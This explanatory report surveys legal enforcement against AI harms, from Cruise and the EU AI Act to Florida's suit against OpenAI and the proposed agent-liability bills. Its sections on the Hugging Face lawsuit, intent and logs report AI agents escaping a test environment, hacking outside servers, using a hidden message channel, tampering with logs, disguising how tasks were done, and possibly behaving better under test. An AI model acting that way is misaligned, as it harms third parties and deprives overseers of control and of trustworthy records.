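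Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, faced nearly all of these. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise's first report to the federal road-safety agency left out the dragging. Three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise later recalled the software in 950 cars. In 2024 it agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million, and then a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

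The fines were negligible for Cruise, on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. The suspension of its permits did far more damage, because Cruise could not carry passengers without them. Prosecutors charged the company over its report rather than its cars' driving. They often do this because a false statement is easier to prove than a reckless design.

### Enforcement under the EU's AI Act

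The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through outside experts, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can then require the maker to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the maker, including for refusing access to the model. For models that were on the market before August 2025, makers have until August 2027 to comply.

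National authorities enforce most of the other rules. They can inspect a high-risk system's documentation and training data, and its source code if they cannot check the system any other way. If the system breaks the rules, they can give the company up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. The high-risk duties start in December 2027, so for now the authorities have little to enforce beyond some transparency rules and the Act's bans, such as the one on software that infers employees' emotions at work. Many governments also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities.

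The Commission appears not to have fined anyone under its new powers yet, so the best evidence of how European enforcement works comes from older laws. In March 2023 Italy's privacy authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it about four weeks later, with an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The order worked quickly because OpenAI wanted to stay in the Italian market.

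Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial-recognition database from photographs on the internet. The Dutch privacy authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024, after Italy, Greece and France had each fined it €20 million. Clearview has no office in the EU and argues that EU law does not apply to it, so the Dutch authority said it would examine whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible.

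The United Kingdom has no general AI law, and its regulators rely on existing powers. In January 2026 the communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images of real people that users had made with its chatbot Grok. The online-safety law behind that investigation allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, a higher maximum than any in the AI Act.

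### Penalties in the United States

American laws written for AI have much lower ceilings than the European one.

| Law | Breach | Maximum fine | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Banned practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover | National authorities |
| AI Act | Most duties on high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | National authorities |
| AI Act | Duties on general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | European Commission |
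| SB 53 | Failing to publish or follow a safety framework, or to report an incident | $1 million per violation | California's attorney general |
| RAISE Act | Similar | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | New York's attorney general |
| Florida's consumer-protection law | Wilful unfair or deceptive practice | Generally $10,000 per violation | Florida's attorney general |

The European limit is the higher of the two figures, except for small companies, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. Only a fine of more than $18 million would change the decision of the firm in Shavell's argument, so SB 53's limit of $1 million would not be enough. Even if California caught every omission, the fine would be far less than the safeguard's net cost, and the state could impose it only if the firm's published framework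 had promised the safeguard. New York's legislature approved fines of $10 million and $30 million, then accepted lower ones in negotiations with the governor.

Consumer-protection law, which is older and can be more powerful, forbids companies to deceive the public, whatever technology they use. In 2024 the Texas attorney general used it against Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' records in at least four hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general thought was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to disclose how it calculates such figures. If the triage firm advertised an accuracy it had never measured, an attorney general could act before any patient was hurt.

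The FTC enforces a similar federal law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the agency has confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. But the agency's approach depends on who runs it. In 2024 it barred Rytr, a maker of AI writing software, from offering a tool that could produce fake reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, it cancelled the order, calling it an undue burden on AI.

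### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state accuses them of marketing ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks, according to the Associated Press (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) lists claims for product liability, negligence and deceptive practices. Florida wants civil penalties and court-ordered changes, including a ban on collecting certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

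The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies heavily on the contrast between OpenAI's advertising and its product. The advertisements show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and the state objects that they do not say ChatGPT can be wrong. OpenAI's warnings to users helped it win the Georgia defamation case, but Florida in effect argues that warnings in the product do not correct the company's advertising.

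The deception claim also spares Florida from having to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, as the families suing OpenAI must. The state mainly has to prove that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead reasonable consumers. The penalties could be large, because the state alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida. If a court counted 100,000 wilful violations at $10,000 each, OpenAI would owe $1 billion, a thousand times SB 53's limit for a single violation. But a court might instead count each advertising campaign as one violation, which would make the total small.

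On 28 September the attorney general, James Uthmeier, also asked for a temporary order. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the order would bar OpenAI and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. Sutton's (2026) *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* reports that Uthmeier's reasons include agents that hacked outside servers and infiltrated government websites, sometimes without OpenAI's knowledge.

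Courts often make orders like the one requested concerning minors. The other request is much more ambitious. A judge would have to decide who counts as independent and what guardrails are sufficient, and no legislature has answered either question. OpenAI also develops its models in California for the whole world, so an order from a court in Highlands County would affect people far beyond Florida.

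### The lawsuit over Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but Hugging Face has not sued. A non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI on 29 September. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, spoke of "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction. The case fits Shavell's concern about wrongdoers that never face a suit, since the obvious victim did not sue even though it had identified OpenAI as responsible.

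*OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC's view that LASST's lawsuit is apparently the first public case to seek to hold a developer liable for harm caused by its own rogue systems. LASST wants a court order rather than damages. The order would forbid OpenAI to access other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through agents. Hacking is already illegal, but if OpenAI breached the order, the judge could punish the company for contempt without a new lawsuit.

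LASST must first show that it has the right to sue. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. Bot Mutiny reports that the group cites dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and others on the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had diverted staff to respond to an insurer's policy. OpenAI could reply that explaining AI incidents is LASST's ordinary work. The company calls the suit "completely without merit".

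The next obstacle is that California's computer-crime law applies to someone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission or causes another to do so. AB 316, which bans the defence that an AI acted autonomously, stops OpenAI from blaming the agents, but whoever brings the case must still prove that OpenAI knew what the agents were doing.

The dates are LASST's best evidence of what OpenAI knew. LASST alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May and seized control of an internal software tool on 26 June. OpenAI took that tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the break-in began on 10 July. A judge might conclude that the company restarted a test it knew to be unsafe. OpenAI can answer that the people who restarted it did not know about the agents' message channel, and that knowing about a leak is different from knowing about an attack on Hugging Face.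 The order LASST requests also contains the word "knowingly", so the same argument could help OpenAI again after another accident.

### Proving intent when software acts

The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the need to prove intent could limit criminal hacking laws, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, generally requires intentional access to a computer without authorisation. Even its offence of recklessly causing damage requires intentional access. OpenAI employees intended to run a test inside a closed environment.

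LASST quotes METR's finding that some AI agents' reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". If an employee had written that, prosecutors could normally attribute the employee's knowledge to the company. American courts have not settled whether prosecutors may do the same with a model's reasoning. Treating such text as a guilty mind would be a large step, because the text may not reflect what drove the model's behaviour.

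Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while a test ran. Oliver Schmidt, a manager who helped to deceive American regulators, received seven years in prison in 2017. Prosecutors could prove intent because people had designed the software to cheat and then lied about it. A similar case would be much harder to bring if an AI model learned in training to behave better during tests, because the deception could arise without anyone having wanted it.

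Legislators could allow liability without proof of intent. Recklessness means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway, which would cover a manager who restarts a test after learning that agents have escaped. Negligence covers a manager who should have known about the risk. Strict liability, which Ohm urged for the gravest harm, applies regardless of what the manager knew or should have known. It suits compensation well but is much harder to justify as grounds for prison.

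### The Senate hearing and the Hawley-Murphy bill

The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted a simple rule, which Liu quotes as "if you break it, you pay for it". LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested letting people sue AI developers and deployers under the federal hacking statute if an agent attacks them. Other Republicans worried more about China. Senator Joni Ernst said that China would not pause if the United States did. The Democrat Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let rogue agents operate unchecked.

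The day before, AI executives had signed commitments at the White House that President Donald Trump called "morally binding". The commitments have no stated penalty, but consumer-protection law could give them some legal force, because a company that publicly promises a safeguard and then omits it might face a deception claim.

*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes the AI Agent Accountability Act, a proposal by Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy that would amend the federal hacking statute to create civil and criminal liability. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack but did not take reasonable precautions. Federal and state attorneys general could enforce the law.

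Roll Call describes the developer's offence differently, as reckless design. The distinction matters because "should have known" is a negligence standard. That standard would be easy to meet, since every frontier developer now tests its models for hacking and knows they can do it. Liability would then depend on whether the precautions were reasonable. OpenAI would have trouble defending tests it ran without its usual filters and monitors. The creator of an open-weight model would face a different problem, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards.

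Such a law might also make companies reluctant to test hacking ability, which would be dangerous. It should probably punish careless containment rather than testing, and the bill's reference to reasonable precautions allows this.

Early accounts disagree about the bill's status. Roll Call and LaCasse wrote that the senators planned to introduce it, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that they had done so. Congress has not passed the bill. If it is still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and the sponsors would have to start again in the Congress elected in November's midterms. Both senators will still be in office then. To become law, the bill would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

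Competing proposals include the AI LEAD Act of 2025, which would let federal and state attorneys general sue over defective AI systems. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, it would make deployers liable in some cases, such as when they substantially modify a system or deliberately misuse it. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports on Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Hugging Face did not lack legal theories, though, so a law that only helps private plaintiffs might not have led to a suit.

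### When executives answer personally

Murphy said that executives responsible for damaging agents could face prison. Under existing American law, a plaintiff generally has to show that an executive took part in a company's wrong or directed it, because holding the job is not enough to make the executive liable. Florida therefore alleges that Altman has "personally chosen which ChatGPT features are greenlit" and that he approved the conduct at issue.

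OpenAI's rules may help Florida here, since they leave final decisions on deployment to the chief executive or someone he designates. Giving one person the final decision is good for accountability, but if courts treat that arrangement as evidence of personal participation, other companies may prefer to leave such decisions to committees.

American food and drug law is stricter. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, over food contaminated by rats in one of its warehouses. Prosecutors did not have to prove intent, only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and did not do so. An executive who was powerless to prevent the problem has a defence. Park was fined $250. The same statute covers medical devices, so if the triage firm sold a version that needed FDA authorisation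 but did not have it, its chief executive could in principle face a misdemeanour charge without having known about it.

British financial regulation is more systematic, and legislators could copy its approach for AI. Since 2016 banks have had to name a senior manager for each important area, and a regulator must approve each manager. A written statement sets out the manager's responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can act against the manager, but it has to prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

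The case of TSB, a British bank, resembles the problems that AI products raise. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts for weeks. Its chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had relied on the supplier's assurances that the system was ready. In 2023 the regulator fined him £81,620 for not checking those assurances properly. The equivalent for the triage assistant would be a named hospital executive who has to ask the medical-software firm what it tested and judge whether its answers make sense.

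Such a rule addresses the problem of many hands fairly directly, because it identifies the responsible person before anything goes wrong. Unlike the moral crumple zone, it also places responsibility on someone who can change the nurse's workload. In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England, about 95% of the firms surveyed thought the scheme had improved behaviour, though they had a reason to answer favourably because their own supervisor was asking. The main danger is that managers spend their time documenting reasonable steps rather than taking them.

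Britain has already applied part of this idea to self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to nominate an individual to answer for the safety information it gives the authorities. If the company withholds information or supplies false information, that person can face charges too.

### Logs, documents and whistleblowers

These tools work only if investigators can find out what happened. In the Hugging Face case, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that agents tried to interfere with logs and disguise how they had completed their tasks. Developers therefore have to store logs where the agents cannot change them. The AI Kill Switch Act would also require companies to preserve forensic records after certain incidents. The office of Rep. Lieu, a sponsor of the bill, says these records include the model's weights and technical data about its operation. Investigators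 would need the weights to rerun the model and check an explanation of what happened.

Keeping every record reduces users' privacy. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to delete. The order lasted several months. A rule that required companies to keep only agent logs and records of serious incidents would expose much less about ordinary users.

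The risk of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to write less down. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, argue that the AI companies that warn most honestly about their products give plaintiffs the most evidence that harm was foreseeable, and they expect company lawyers to ask for less candour. The same documents can help a defendant by showing that it recognised a danger and worked to reduce it, but a lawyer cannot know in advance how a jury will read them. Compulsory records weaken the incentive to stay silent, because a missing test report is then itself a breach. US law also allows up to 20 years in prison for destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation.

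Employees may know things that no record contains. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not retaliate against certain employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. These employees are only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who noticed agents on the internet would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected illegality. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

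Employees who speak out need protection because a company can penalise them financially. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take back shares that departing employees had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who testified at the September hearing, refused to sign. After journalists revealed the terms, OpenAI dropped them and said it had never taken anyone's shares back. Laws against retaliation also need someone willing to enforce them against powerful people. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter.

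### Whether federal law should override state laws

American enforcement could change a great deal if Congress overrides state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed long-term freeze on such laws from a budget bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. States would keep general laws, such as those against fraud and those protecting children.

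Supporters of an override argue that a model is the same product in every state, and that fifty sets of rules would burden small companies most because they cannot afford lawyers to handle them all. Florida's request against OpenAI is a good example for them, since a judge in one county could restrict the development of models that people use everywhere, and another state might order something incompatible.

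Opponents answer that Congress has provided nothing to replace the state laws. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson did not plan to act on AI before the midterms and warned against smothering innovation. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are also so similar that complying with both is less of a burden than the talk of fifty regimes suggests. Most of the cases against AI companies, including Florida's suit, LASST's suit and the ChatGPT product-liability cases, rest on state law.

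*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft of a compromise that would override state AI laws but impose a federal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Replacing state laws with federal ones of similar force is easier to defend than abolishing them, but it would leave enforcement to whichever administration is in power, and the FTC's reversal on Rytr shows how quickly enforcement can change.

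The White House's proposal would protect AI companies from penalties when third parties misuse their products. The idea has an obvious appeal, since few people would fine a carmaker because a bank robber drove its car. Congress gave gun makers similar protection in 2005, with exceptions that include some design defects and sellers who knowingly break the law. The proposal would conflict with state plans such as Florida's proposed Stop Rogue AI Act, which Forkast reports would create criminal and civil liability for companies that fail to fix known loopholes.

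The proposal's protection for developers depends on details that the recommendations leave open. It would not help OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI ran the agents itself. It would probably not apply to the triage assistant either, unless the hospital or nurse broke the law. It could matter a great deal in cases like the shooting at Florida State University, in which a user committed the crime but the plaintiff says the product encouraged him. If "penalising" covers only fines, his victims could still sue for damages. If it also covers damages, they could lose their claim even if the developer had known about the danger and could have removed it cheaply.
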